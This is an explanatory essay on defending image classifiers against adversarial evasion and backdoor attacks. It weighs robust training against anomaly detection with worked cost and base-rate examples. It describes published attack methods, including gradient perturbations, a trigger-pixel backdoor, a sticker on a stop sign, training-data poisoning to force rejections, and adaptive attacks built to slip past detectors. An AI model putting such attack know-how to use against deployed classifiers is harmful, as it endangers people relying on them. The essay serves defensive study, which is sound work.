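# Robust classification or anomaly detection against adversarial attacks: when each is the better defence

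## Evasion attacks, backdoors and the two kinds of defence

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit" for a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Most classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples. Some people want a classifier to give a wrong answer, and the study of their attacks is called adversarial machine learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a filter and still leave it readable. Interest grew sharply after 2014, once it became clear that deep neural networks for image recognition had the same weakness.

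An attacker can alter the inputs that a finished classifier receives (an evasion attack) or tamper with its training so that a chosen pattern later produces a chosen answer (a backdoor attack). A defender can build a robust classifier, which gives the correct label even when someone has altered the input, or add a detector that flags signs of attack so that the system refuses to answer. The review *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) argues that noticing an attack can be worth more than answering correctly in spite of it. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. Which defence is better depends on how well each can be made to work and on how much a right answer to an attacked input is worth.

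### An evasion attack on one image

An image classifier receives each image as a list of numbers. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten categories, has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. A neural network uses these numbers to compute one score per category and predicts the category with the highest score. This rule divides the space of all possible images into regions, one per category. The decision boundary between two categories is the set of points where their scores tie for highest. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the correct category gets a low score.

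An evasion attack pushes an input over the boundary with a change that a person would not notice or would not think important. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the best-known demonstration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), using an image classifier called GoogLeNet. They took a photograph of a panda and worked out, for each number in the image, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. They then moved every number one small step in the direction that increased the loss. The step was 0.007 in the network's own units, about the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image can record, but the network now labelled the panda a gibbon. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the demonstration.

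Steps this small are enough because their effects add up across many inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to networks behaving almost linearly over short distances. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of *n* inputs whose weights have average size *m*. If the attacker moves each input by ε in the direction that its weight favours, the score shifts by ε × *m* × *n*. With 3,072 inputs between 0 and 1, an average weight size of 0.1 and a step of 0.01, the score shifts by about 3. Random noise of the same size changes the score very little because its effects mostly cancel.

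### A backdoor attack on one training set

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted a backdoor in a classifier of handwritten digits. They copied randomly chosen training images and added one bright pixel (the trigger) to the bottom right corner of each copy. They then gave the copies the label the attacker wanted and trained the network on the enlarged set. They repeated this for all 90 combinations of true digit and target digit. At least 99.9% of images with the trigger received the attacker's label. The error rate on clean images never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points, so a buyer who tested such a network only on clean images would not notice the backdoor.

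The same method worked on American road signs. With a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger, the network classified 90.3% of the marked stop signs as speed limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

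Gu and colleagues liken adversarial examples to bugs in a model that nobody has sabotaged, whereas a backdoor is installed by the attacker. An evasion attacker usually computes a new change for each image and needs some way to learn about the classifier. A backdoor attacker needs access to the training data or the model, but afterwards anyone can cause the error with a trigger such as a yellow sticker.

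### Distance and the perturbation radius

A claim that a classifier resists evasion means little without a limit on how far the attacker may move the input. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) set out the usual measures of this distance for images whose values run from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

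Suppose an image has four grey pixels, each at 0.50. One attacker moves every pixel up or down by 0.03. The ℓ∞ distance is 0.03, and the ℓ2 distance is √(4 × 0.03²) = 0.06. Another attacker changes only one pixel, by 0.06, so both distances are 0.06. The two attacks are the same size in ℓ2, but an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03 allows only the first.

The limit is the perturbation radius, written ε. The radii in common use are conventions. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) takes them from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. For CIFAR-10 they are an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 (eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale of image files, or about 0.03) or an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, the ℓ∞ radius is 4/255. The two CIFAR-10 radii aren't interchangeable, because changing all 3,072 values of an image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 radius.

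Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly, and a robustness guarantee covers only changes within its radius. The digit backdoor turns one dark pixel bright, an ℓ∞ distance of nearly 1. That is about thirty times larger than 8/255, so a guarantee at that radius doesn't cover the change, however harmless the pixel looks to a person.

### Adversarial training

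Defenders have tried several ways to build a robust classifier, among them blurring the input to wash out the attack and training with a mathematical proof of stability. The main one is adversarial training, which means training on attacked images with their correct labels. *QShield* (2026) still lists it, together with a few provable methods, as the most consistently effective defence. Goodfellow and colleagues had used a single attack step per image, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form, a search inside a search:

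$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, *x* for a training image, *y* for its correct label, δ for the attacker's change and *L* for the loss. The attacker chooses δ to maximise the loss, which is the inner problem, and the defender chooses θ to minimise that maximum, which is the outer one. In practice the training loop runs as follows.

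1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point within the radius.
2. Compute how the loss depends on each pixel value, and move every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If a value has left the permitted range around the original, pull it back to the edge.
3. Repeat the previous step several times. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 within a radius of 8, on the 0-to-255 scale.
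4. Give the resulting images their original labels and adjust the weights to lower the loss on them. Then go on to the next batch, where the search starts afresh against the changed network.

Because of the seven search steps, each update takes roughly eight passes of gradient computation, compared with one in ordinary training. Versions that need less computation can fail completely. When Mądry and colleagues trained with a single large step, the network overfitted to that one kind of change and had no resistance to the multi-step search.

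Robust training also reduces accuracy on clean images. An ordinary boundary only has to separate points, but a robust one has to avoid a whole box around every point, which requires a more complicated shape and a larger network. Some small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained this way assigned every image to the same category. In 2017, their large CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training, and 45.8% under their strongest attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison, at the same radius of 8/255, reaches 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under attack, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on clean images.

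Accuracy measured under attack is only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might cause more errors. RobustBench therefore uses AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, so that models are at least tested in the same way.

### Detectors

A detector can add a test before or beside the classifier without changing the classifier itself. In the arrangement that Miller and colleagues describe, the network processes the image and the detector scores how abnormal the activity of the internal layers looks. If the score passes a threshold, the system rejects the input instead of labelling it. Against backdoors, a defender can also test the training data or the finished model before anyone uses the model.

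An anomaly detector learns only from normal data. Other detectors are classifiers trained on examples of known attacks. Reviews such as Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, and evaluations such as *MEAD* (2022) call the first kind unsupervised and the second supervised. *Nowhere to Hide* (2022), which proposes an anomaly detector, says that supervised detectors usually score better but may miss new kinds of attack. An unsupervised detector can easily become supervised by accident. Miller and colleagues point out that tuning a detector's settings on attack examples makes it supervised, even if it is described as unsupervised.

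This kind of anomaly detection also differs from out-of-distribution detection, which looks for unfamiliar but harmless inputs. A photograph of a bird given to a vehicle classifier fits none of its labels, but it isn't an attack, and it is very different from any image of a vehicle. An adversarial example differs only slightly from a normal image, and an attacker may have chosen it because it evades detection. A detector's success on unfamiliar inputs is therefore weak evidence that it will catch attacks. Rejecting inputs that get low-confidence predictions isn't enough either, because classifiers often assign high confidence to their predictions on attacked inputs. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' tests on digits, a network mislabelled 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

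### Measuring the two defences

The table gives invented numbers for an example with 100 test images, a classifier and a detector. The attacker may change any image within a fixed radius. In the last three rows, the attacker has run one particular attack and submitted one altered copy of each image.

| Measure | What it counts | Toy value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Unaltered images that the classifier alone labels correctly | 94 of 100 |
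| Robust accuracy | Images that the classifier alone labels correctly under every change within the radius | 70 of 100 |
| False alarm rate | Unaltered images that the detector flags | 5 of 100 |
| Robust accuracy with detection | Images that the whole system labels correctly when clean, and either labels correctly or rejects under every change within the radius | 78 of 100 |
| Detection rate | Attacked images that the detector flags | 80 of 100 |
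| Effective attack success rate | Attacked images that the classifier mislabels and the detector misses | 12 of 100 |
| AUC | Chance that a random attacked image gets a higher anomaly score than a random clean one | 0.92 |

Robust accuracy with detection follows Tramèr's definition, which counts rejecting a clean image as an error. Otherwise, a system that rejected everything would score 100. Suppose the classifier would have been right about four of the five clean images that the detector flags. The system then labels 90 clean images correctly instead of 94. If the attacker can find a change that both fools the classifier and evades the detector for 12 of those 90, the other 78 count towards robust accuracy.

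Lowering the detector's threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold, and the AUC is the area under that curve. With 100 clean and 100 attacked images, there are 10,000 ways to pair a clean image with an attacked one, and an AUC of 0.92 means that the attacked image has the higher score in 9,200 of those pairs. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC covers all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. Another detector with the same AUC of 0.92 might catch no attacks until its threshold was so low that it flagged 8 in every 100 clean images.

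Robust accuracy, with or without detection, is a claim about every change within the radius. A detection rate or an AUC describes one set of attacked images, and a different attack can give a very different number. Because they measure different things, a detection rate of 80% is not a better result than a robust accuracy of 70%.

### What the attacker knows

All of these results depend on what the attacker knows about the classifier and, if there is one, the detector. Aldahdooh and colleagues grade these two kinds of knowledge separately. Three combinations of them matter most.

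An attacker may know almost nothing about either, though Biggio and Roli observe that anyone who attacks an image classifier knows roughly what it is for and that its inputs are pixels. Such an attacker can query the classifier, train a substitute on its outputs and attack the substitute. Adversarial examples that fool the substitute often fool the original too.

An attacker who knows the classifier but not the detector can compute which changes cause a wrong label, but has to guess which of them the detector will miss. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting for how confident the classifier should be in the wrong label. Miller and colleagues note that an attacker who can't see the detector has no clear basis for choosing this setting.

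An attacker who knows both the classifier and the detector can search for a change that produces the wrong label and keeps the anomaly score below the threshold. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed against the specific defence in use. Full knowledge is usually called "white box", but the term is ambiguous here. Miller and colleagues use it for knowledge of the classifier and any detector, while Aldahdooh and colleagues use it for knowledge of the classifier alone. When a robust classifier is used alone, a test that uses its gradients already covers an attacker who knows the whole defence. A detector tested only against "white box" attacks on the classifier may never have been tested against such an attacker.

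Miller and colleagues point out that a backdoor attacker may need no knowledge of the classifier, only legitimate examples to alter and a way to get them into the training set. Knowing how the defender will inspect the data or the model matters more.

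## What a correct label is worth and what a false alarm costs

The review *Adversarial Learning Targeting Deep Neural Network Classification* (Miller and colleagues, *Proceedings of the IEEE*, 2020) gives three reasons why detecting an attack can be worth more than labelling the input correctly. Some attacked inputs have no clear correct label. Often the attacker is the only person waiting for the answer. And an alarm lets the operator respond to the attack, which a correct label alone doesn't. Miller and colleagues add that detection may be impractical if it raises too many false alarms, but they don't say how many is too many.

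### Inputs with no correct label

Miller and colleagues show a grid of handwritten digits altered by an attack called JSMA. JSMA changes one pixel at a time, picking the one that brings the image closest to the decision boundary, and stops when the label flips or it reaches its pixel limit. The changes are few but large, so they leave white specks all over the image. Some of the altered 5s, 3s and 8s are hard for a person to read. If a robust classifier labels one of these 5s correctly, it has recovered the original label, but a person looking at the altered image couldn't confirm it. Miller and colleagues conclude that a classifier exposed to evasion attacks needs at least a "don't know" category.

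The premise is strong for large changes but weak for the small ones on which researchers test most robust classifiers. JSMA limits the number of pixels that change but lets each of them change a lot. At the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, a person can generally still tell what the picture shows, so the correct label is as clear as it was before the attack. The premise also supports only a "don't know" answer for unclear images, which a system can give without detecting whether someone is attacking it. A badly written 5 that nobody has tampered with deserves that answer too.

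### Who is waiting for the answer

Miller and colleagues distinguish two ways for an altered digital input to reach a classifier. In the first, the attacker takes an image from a private collection, alters it and submits it, perhaps to a website that checks identities. No honest person asked for this image to be classified, so a correct label is no use to anyone honest. In the second, an honest person sends an image, and the attacker intercepts and alters it before it reaches the classifier. A correct label is then useful to the sender, provided that it gets back to them. An attacker who also controls the return path can replace the label.

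The correct label has value of its own only when an honest user sent the input and receives the reply. Miller and colleagues accept that this may be common, but they point out that an attacker who intercepts and alters the user's image faces two difficulties that an attacker submitting its own images doesn't. Standard encryption between the user and the classifier would defeat the interception. The interceptor also doesn't know the image's true label, so if the classifier was going to get the image wrong, a change that flips its answer might correct the mistake. This second difficulty is serious only where the classifier makes many errors. If the classifier is right 94 times in 100, the interceptor can treat its prediction as the true label and will seldom be mistaken.

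The claim about attackers as sources is too strong for filters. A spammer writes and sends the spam, but the owner of the mailbox benefits when the filter correctly labels it. An app store also benefits when its scanner recognises malware that an attacker submitted. For filters, the argument shows only that a correct label has little advantage over a rejection. If the filter holds a suspicious message for review, the owner is just as safe, and a correct label saves only the work of reviewing it. For a lock that controls entry to a building, even that saving mostly disappears, because refusing entry is the right response to an impostor anyway.

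A bigger gap is that Miller and colleagues, in a footnote, exclude physical attacks such as defacing a road sign from the analysis. Suppose someone puts a sticker on a stop sign, as Gu and colleagues did with a Post-it note. The car's own camera takes the picture, nobody intercepts it, and the car acts on the classifier's answer. A correct label is valuable here because the user is honest and receives the reply. The car needs the label "stop sign", and a warning that the picture is odd is a poor substitute.

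### What an alarm makes possible

The third reason to prefer detection is that an alarm lets the operator respond to the attack. If a robust classifier labels an attacked image correctly, the operator doesn't learn of the attack, and the attacker can keep trying. After an alarm, the operator can demand further proof of identity from the account that sent the image and block the account if it provides none. Miller and colleagues suggest that an autonomous car could slow down, pull over, stop and wait for instructions. In a hospital that uses a classifier to screen scans, a radiologist shouldn't diagnose from an image that someone has altered, even if the classifier labels it correctly. An alarm lets the hospital scan the patient again.

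This is a good reason to have a detector, but not to do without a robust classifier. A system can run both, and Miller and colleagues themselves say that the system should still try its best to classify when it detects no attack. Responses to a detected attack also vary greatly in how long they take. A user can enter a second password in seconds, while scanning a patient again requires another appointment.

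Stopping a car can be worse than letting it drive on. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage, and the spike in requests created a backlog that left some cars waiting long enough to add to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the prospect of hundreds of frozen robotaxis getting in the way during an earthquake, flood or fire. Nobody had attacked the cars, but the outage overloaded a fallback that worked well when cars used it one at a time.

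### Attackers who want a rejection

So far the attacker has wanted a wrong label, but some people would be just as happy if the system stopped answering. In 2023, members of a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel placed traffic cones on the hoods of driverless taxis. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes dozens of these protests over a few months. A car with a cone on its hood sat with its lights flashing until someone removed the cone. The protesters wanted the cars to stop, and this was easy because the cars were built to stop when uncertain. A cone isn't an adversarial example, though, and there's no sign that the cars mistook it for an attack.

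Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, turned the idea into a deliberate attack on a classifier. The classifier used a certifier, a program that tries to prove, for each input, that no change within the radius could alter the label. If the proof fails, the system gives no label and passes the input to a fallback, such as a human reviewer. The attackers added images to the training set, each with a small white patch in the corner and a random label, so the network couldn't learn a stable label for images with the patch. Its scores for the categories stayed close together, but the certifier needs a clear gap between them to prove that the label is safe.

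In one test on handwritten digits, the certifier could prove 92.1% of the labels at a radius of 0.02 before the attack. After the attack, it could prove 91.5% on clean images but only 15.7% on images with the patch. Across Lorenz and colleagues' experiments, poisoning 1% of the training data reduced the provable share by up to 95 percentage points.

They also give a formula for the average cost per input, which is $c_{\text{model}} + a\,c_{\text{fallback}}$ if the model costs $c_{\text{model}}$ per input, the fallback costs $c_{\text{fallback}}$ and the system rejects a share $a$ of inputs. A person takes roughly a thousand times as long as a network to classify something. If cost follows time, sending 1% of inputs to a person makes the average input 11 times as expensive as using the model alone, and an attacker who pushes the share to 50% makes it about 500 times as expensive. In practice,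 the system runs out of reviewers before the cost rises that far. Lorenz and colleagues describe an app store whose staff check every app that the automatic scan can't clear. An attacker who hides the trigger in a widely used software library fills the queue with other people's apps, and nobody can release an update.

An anomaly detector is probably easier to abuse in this way than a certifier. The attacker doesn't have to poison anything. It only has to make an input look abnormal, which is much easier than making one look normal while fooling the classifier. The harm is limited if the attacker can only submit inputs from its own account, since the operator can block that account. The harm is greater if all users share one team of reviewers, or if the attacker can alter other people's inputs.

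Robust accuracy with detection hides this problem, because it counts any rejection of an altered input as a success, even if the change was tiny and the classifier could easily have labelled the input correctly. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that if a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign, a human may need to step in. They tested CCAT, an earlier method that rejects low-confidence predictions, on handwritten digits with a radius of 0.4. It rejected only 1.82% of clean images and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5%. Yet for 99.3% of the test images, some change of 0.02 or less caused a rejection. If rejections of changes that small counted as errors, its score would be at most 0.7%.

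Chen and colleagues propose a rejection cost that shrinks as the change grows. In the simplest version it falls in a straight line from 1 for a clean image to 0 at the edge of the radius:

$$\text{cost of rejecting a change of size } s \;=\; 1 - \frac{s}{\varepsilon}$$

With a radius of 0.4, the loss is 0.95 for rejecting a change of 0.02 and 0.25 for rejecting a change of 0.3, compared with 1 for a wrong label. A system's total loss on an image is the largest loss the attacker can cause, whether through a wrong label or a rejection. The lower loss for rejecting larger changes suits the ambiguous digits well, because large changes are the ones that can leave an image without a clear label.

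### The two defences as expected costs

To compare the defences, suppose a share *p* of all inputs is attacked. One system adds a detector to an ordinary classifier and rejects whatever the detector flags. The detector has a detection rate *d* and a false alarm rate *f*. The other system replaces the ordinary classifier with a robust one, which loses a share *g* of clean accuracy and labels a share *r* of attacked inputs correctly.

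Four costs matter. *M* is the cost of a miss, meaning that an attacked input gets a wrong label and nobody notices. *E* is the cost of a wrong label on a clean input, *R* the cost of rejecting a clean input and *R*ₐ the cost of rejecting an attacked one. Assume that every attacked input the detector misses also fools the ordinary classifier. The average cost per input, on top of what an ordinary classifier's mistakes would cost with no attackers around, is then

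$$C_{\text{detector}} = (1-p)\,fR + p\,\big[\,dR_a + (1-d)M\,\big]$$

$$C_{\text{robust}} = (1-p)\,gE + p\,(1-r)M$$

These leave out one small saving, which is that some of the clean inputs a detector rejects would have received a wrong label anyway. Subtracting one line from the other shows that detection is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,(fR - gE) \;<\; p\,\big[\,(d-r)M - dR_a\,\big]$$

The left side is the extra harm detection does on clean inputs, and the right side is the harm it prevents on attacked ones. When attacks are very rare, *p* is close to zero and the condition reduces to *fR* < *gE*. The detection rate and the robust accuracy drop out, and the choice depends on whether false alarms do more harm than lost accuracy. When attacks are common, the choice depends on whether *d* exceeds *r* by enough to offset the harm from rejections.

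The value of a label depends mostly on the size of *R*ₐ. If the attacker is the source and no honest user is waiting, *R*ₐ is close to zero. If an alarm lets the operator prevent further attacks, *R*ₐ is negative, because the rejection does some good. For a car in front of a defaced stop sign, *R*ₐ may be larger than *R*. If the attacker wants rejections, *R*ₐ measures the attacker's success. Inputs with no clear label lower *r*, since a classifier can label them correctly only by luck.

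Natural noise affects *g* and *f*. Miller and colleagues agree that classifiers should withstand noise, rotation and changes in lighting, but complain that the robust classifiers in their review were built only to withstand attacks. Robust training doesn't automatically help with natural disturbances. If it does help, the classifier regains in use some of the accuracy it loses on clean test images, and *g* is smaller than it looks. For a detector, *f* could be larger than it looks, because the detector may flag a photograph taken in heavy rain as abnormal.

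The comparison is fair only if *d* and *r* describe the same attacker, with the same knowledge of the defence.

### One million inputs, one hundred attacks

Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacked, and its detector has a detection rate of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 0.01. The detector catches 90 of the attacked inputs, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the 10,089 alarms are real.

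The general formula is Bayes' theorem, which gives the chance that an alarm is real as

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

People tend to look at the 0.9 and the 0.01 and forget about *p*, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works out its consequences for software that watches computer networks for break-ins. The paper's example is a small office whose machines write 1,000,000 log records a day. The office faces two attempted intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in ten records, so 20 records in the million are signs of an attack. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If the rate were 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

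Axelsson thought the staff who respond to intrusion alarms would be the weak point. No one had run experiments on them, so he turned to studies of control rooms in power stations, steel mills and ships. These suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. If staff ignore every alarm, they catch no attacks, however well the detector does in tests. The anomaly detectors he could find results for had false alarm rates at least ten times too high for his office. Those detectors are long out of date, but the arithmetic applies to any detector that looks for something rare. For the million inputs, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11,000 before half the alarms were real.

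*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) describes the dilemma this creates for the operator. Acting on every alarm takes a lot of resources, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. A second automatic detector can also help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones would remain after both checks. Full independence is unlikely, though, because two detectors will often wrongly flag the same clean images.

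The low base rate of attacks is as much a problem for the robust classifier as for the detector. Suppose the robust classifier loses 3 points of clean accuracy, which is about half the gap between the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and the most robust one in Bunzel's comparison. It then mislabels 29,997 clean inputs that an ordinary classifier would have got right. If its robust accuracy is 0.7, it labels 70 of the 100 attacked inputs correctly. That is about 430 new errors for every attack it resists, compared with 111 false alarms for every attack the detector catches. The new errors are less visible because, unlike false alarms, they usually aren't sent to anyone for review.

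On clean inputs alone, the detector does less harm than the robust classifier as long as a rejection is less than three times as bad as an error. If *R*ₐ equals *R*, the detector is worth having only if a miss is more than about 112 times as bad as a rejection, and the robust classifier only if a miss is more than about 430 times as bad as an ordinary error.

### Changing the attack rate

The next table uses the same error rates and adds invented costs. An ordinary error costs 1 unit, a rejection costs 5 because a person has to look at the input, and a miss costs 1,000. The last three columns give the total cost in thousands of units per million inputs.

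| Attacked inputs per million | Share of alarms that are real | No defence | Detector | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09% | 10.0 | 51.0 | 33.0 |
| 100 | 0.9% | 100.0 | 60.4 | 60.0 |
| 1,000 | 8% | 1,000.0 | 154.5 | 330.0 |
| 10,000 | 48% | 10,000.0 | 1,094.5 | 3,029.7 |

With 10 attacks in a million inputs, doing nothing is cheapest. With 100, the two defences cost almost the same. Above that, the detector is cheaper because missed attacks account for most of the cost, and it stops 90% of attacks while the robust classifier stops 70%. At 1,000 attacks, more than nine in ten alarms are still false, yet the detector costs less than half as much as the robust classifier. A detector can therefore be worth its cost even when most of its alarms are false, provided that staff keep responding to them.

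The penalty for a rejection matters most when attacks are rare. With 100 attacks and a rejection penalty of 1 (for example, the camera takes a second picture), the detector's total loss falls to about 20,000 units, a third of the robust classifier's. With a penalty of 50, it rises to about 514,000, five times the loss with no defence. A system that can't pause, or has few people to review its alarms, faces the higher penalty.

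We can also use the table to estimate how much each part of Miller and colleagues' argument matters. If the attacker is always the source of an attacked input, rejecting that input costs nothing. At 1,000 attacks, this saves 4,500 units out of about 154,000, or 3%. Whether anyone wanted the correct label makes little difference as long as a miss costs far more than a rejection.

The ability to respond to an alarm can matter far more. Suppose an attacker with one account plans 20 independent attempts. On average, six succeed against the robust classifier and two succeed against a detector that only rejects flagged inputs. If the operator blocks the account at the first alarm, the attacker averages about 0.1 successes before losing it. This is the best case for detection, and it assumes that the attacker can't open another account or reuse a change that has already got through.

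Under the same rule, with a false alarm rate of 0.01, an honest user who submits 100 clean inputs has a 63% chance of triggering at least one alarm and losing the account. Asking for extra proof of identity, as Miller and colleagues suggest, is much better than an outright block, because an honest user can pass the check and carry on.

These sums depend heavily on the detection rate of 0.9. If an adaptive attack reduced it to 0.6 while the robust classifier stayed at 0.7, the detector would cost about 453,000 units at 1,000 attacks, compared with 330,000 for the robust classifier. At these prices, the robust classifier would also be cheaper at every other attack rate.

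## How an anomaly detector recognises an attacked input

The calculations above assumed a detection rate of 0.9. Whether a real detector can reach that rate depends on what it measures. *When Not to Classify* (Miller, Wang and Kesidis, 2017) describes a detector called ADA (Anomaly Detection of Attacks), which examines a network's activations, the numbers its internal layers compute in turning pixels into category scores. An attacker's change to an image may be invisible, but it has to alter the last layers' activations a good deal to change the label. ADA relies on the hypothesis that a program can recognise this alteration even when a person can't see the change to the image.

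### Two signs of an attack

Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cat until the network labels it "dog". The detector that ADA builds on checked only whether the activations were unusual for a dog. According to Miller and colleagues, this check failed when Carlini and Wagner tested it with their own attack on CIFAR-10 images. In 80% of cases, the detector scored the attacked image as more typical than the original.

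ADA also checks whether the activations fit another class too well. If the attack changes a cat image so little that a person still sees a cat, its activations probably resemble a cat's far more than a normal dog image's do. Compared with normal images of the class the network chose, an attacked image should therefore fit that class worse and its original class better. The defender doesn't know the original class, but can guess it by finding which class other than "dog" fits the activations best.

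### From activations to a score

The defender prepares ADA once, after training the network, and needs no attacked images to do so. They run the clean training images through the network and record the activations of one layer, usually the last one before the scores. For each class, they then fit a density model, a function that is high where the activations of that class's clean images are common and low where they are rare. Miller and colleagues build these models from sums of bell curves.

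For each new input, ADA then works as follows.

1. Run the network, and note the class it chooses (*c*) and the activations.
2. Evaluate the density models of all the other classes at those activations. The class with the highest density (*s*) is the guess at the original class.
3. Rescale the densities of *c* and *s* so that they add up to 1. Call the result *P*.
4. Take the network's own probabilities for *c* and *s* and rescale them in the same way. Call the result *Q*.
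5. Compute how far *P* departs from *Q*, and flag the input if the answer exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, give it the label *c*.

The measure in the last step is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart:

$$D(P\|Q) = P_c \ln\frac{P_c}{Q_c} + P_s \ln\frac{P_s}{Q_s}$$

Say the network gives the altered picture a probability of 0.891 for "dog" and 0.009 for "cat", with the rest spread over other classes. Rescaling gives *Q* = (0.99, 0.01). If the density at the picture's activations is four times as high for cats as for dogs, *P* = (0.2, 0.8), and the score is

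$$0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.99} + 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.01} \approx -0.32 + 3.51 = 3.19$$

A clean picture of a dog that gets the same *Q* from the network but has *P* = (0.98, 0.02) scores about 0.004. Any threshold between this score and the attacked picture's score would catch the attack and let the clean picture through.

Nearly all of the 3.19 comes from the second term, because the density models give "cat" 80 times the probability that the network does. Uncertainty alone doesn't raise the score. If a picture could be either animal, and both *P* and *Q* are (0.6, 0.4), the score is zero. ADA therefore doesn't provide a "don't know" answer for ambiguous inputs such as a badly written 5, so that option has to be added separately if it is needed.

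The divergence isn't symmetric, so the order of the two sets of probabilities matters. Miller and colleagues treat *P* as the true distribution because they think the density models reflect uncertainty about the class better than the network's own probabilities. Swapping the two made detection worse in their experiments.

### Improving the basic score

The second sign helps less than the argument for it implies. Miller and colleagues compared ADA with the earlier detector, using the same kind of density model on the same layer. Against Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack on CIFAR-10, ADA's AUC was 0.829 and the earlier detector's was 0.827. The second sign raised the AUC much more, from 0.78 to 0.92, in a test on handwritten digits where they trained on clean images but mixed noisy ones into the test set. Noise makes a clean digit less typical of its own class, which is enough to trigger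 the earlier detector, but it doesn't necessarily make a 3 look like an 8.

Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 came from later additions. Computing the score at three layers and keeping the highest value, along with a better density model for the last of them, raised the AUC to 0.876. Two further changes raised it to 0.924. One was to average over all possible original classes, weighted by how well each fits the activations, in place of a single guess. The other was to allow for the mistakes that the network makes anyway:

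$$\text{score} = \sum_{s \neq c} \Pr(s)\,\frac{D(P^{(s)}\|Q^{(s)})}{\Pr(\text{label } c \mid \text{true class } s)}$$

The denominator is the share of clean images of class *s* that the network labels *c*. Suppose the network labels 5% of cats and 0.1% of trucks as dogs. A divergence of 1 then becomes 20 if the image seems to have been a cat before the attack and 1,000 if it seems to have been a truck, because an ordinary mistake is a much less likely explanation for the truck. The weighting needs enough data to estimate how often the network confuses each pair of classes. In their later review, Miller and colleagues omitted the weighting for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and only 500 training images for each.

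The final version of ADA models the activations two at a time. A layer with 400 activations has 79,800 pairs, and each pair gets its own density models and score. Modelling pairs helps detect attacks that disturb only a few activations, which a model of the whole layer can easily miss. Against JSMA, the attack that leaves white specks on digits, the pairwise version raised the AUC from 0.94 to 0.99.

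A crude detector also did well against JSMA. Miller and colleagues counted the separate white regions in each image. A clean digit is usually one connected shape, while the specks JSMA leaves form extra regions. The count alone gave an AUC of 0.97. However, this detector only works on attacks that leave specks, and someone would need to have seen such an attack to think of it.

### Flagging disagreement between two classifiers

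Another kind of detector, which needs no density models, runs an ordinary classifier and a robust one on the same input and flags the input if their labels differ. For example, an attack might change the ordinary classifier's label from "cat" to "dog" while the robust classifier still answers "cat". The detector also flags the input if the attack fools both classifiers into giving different wrong labels, so its detection rate can be higher than the robust classifier's accuracy under attack. A variant uses a single classifier and compares its labels before and after blurring the image.

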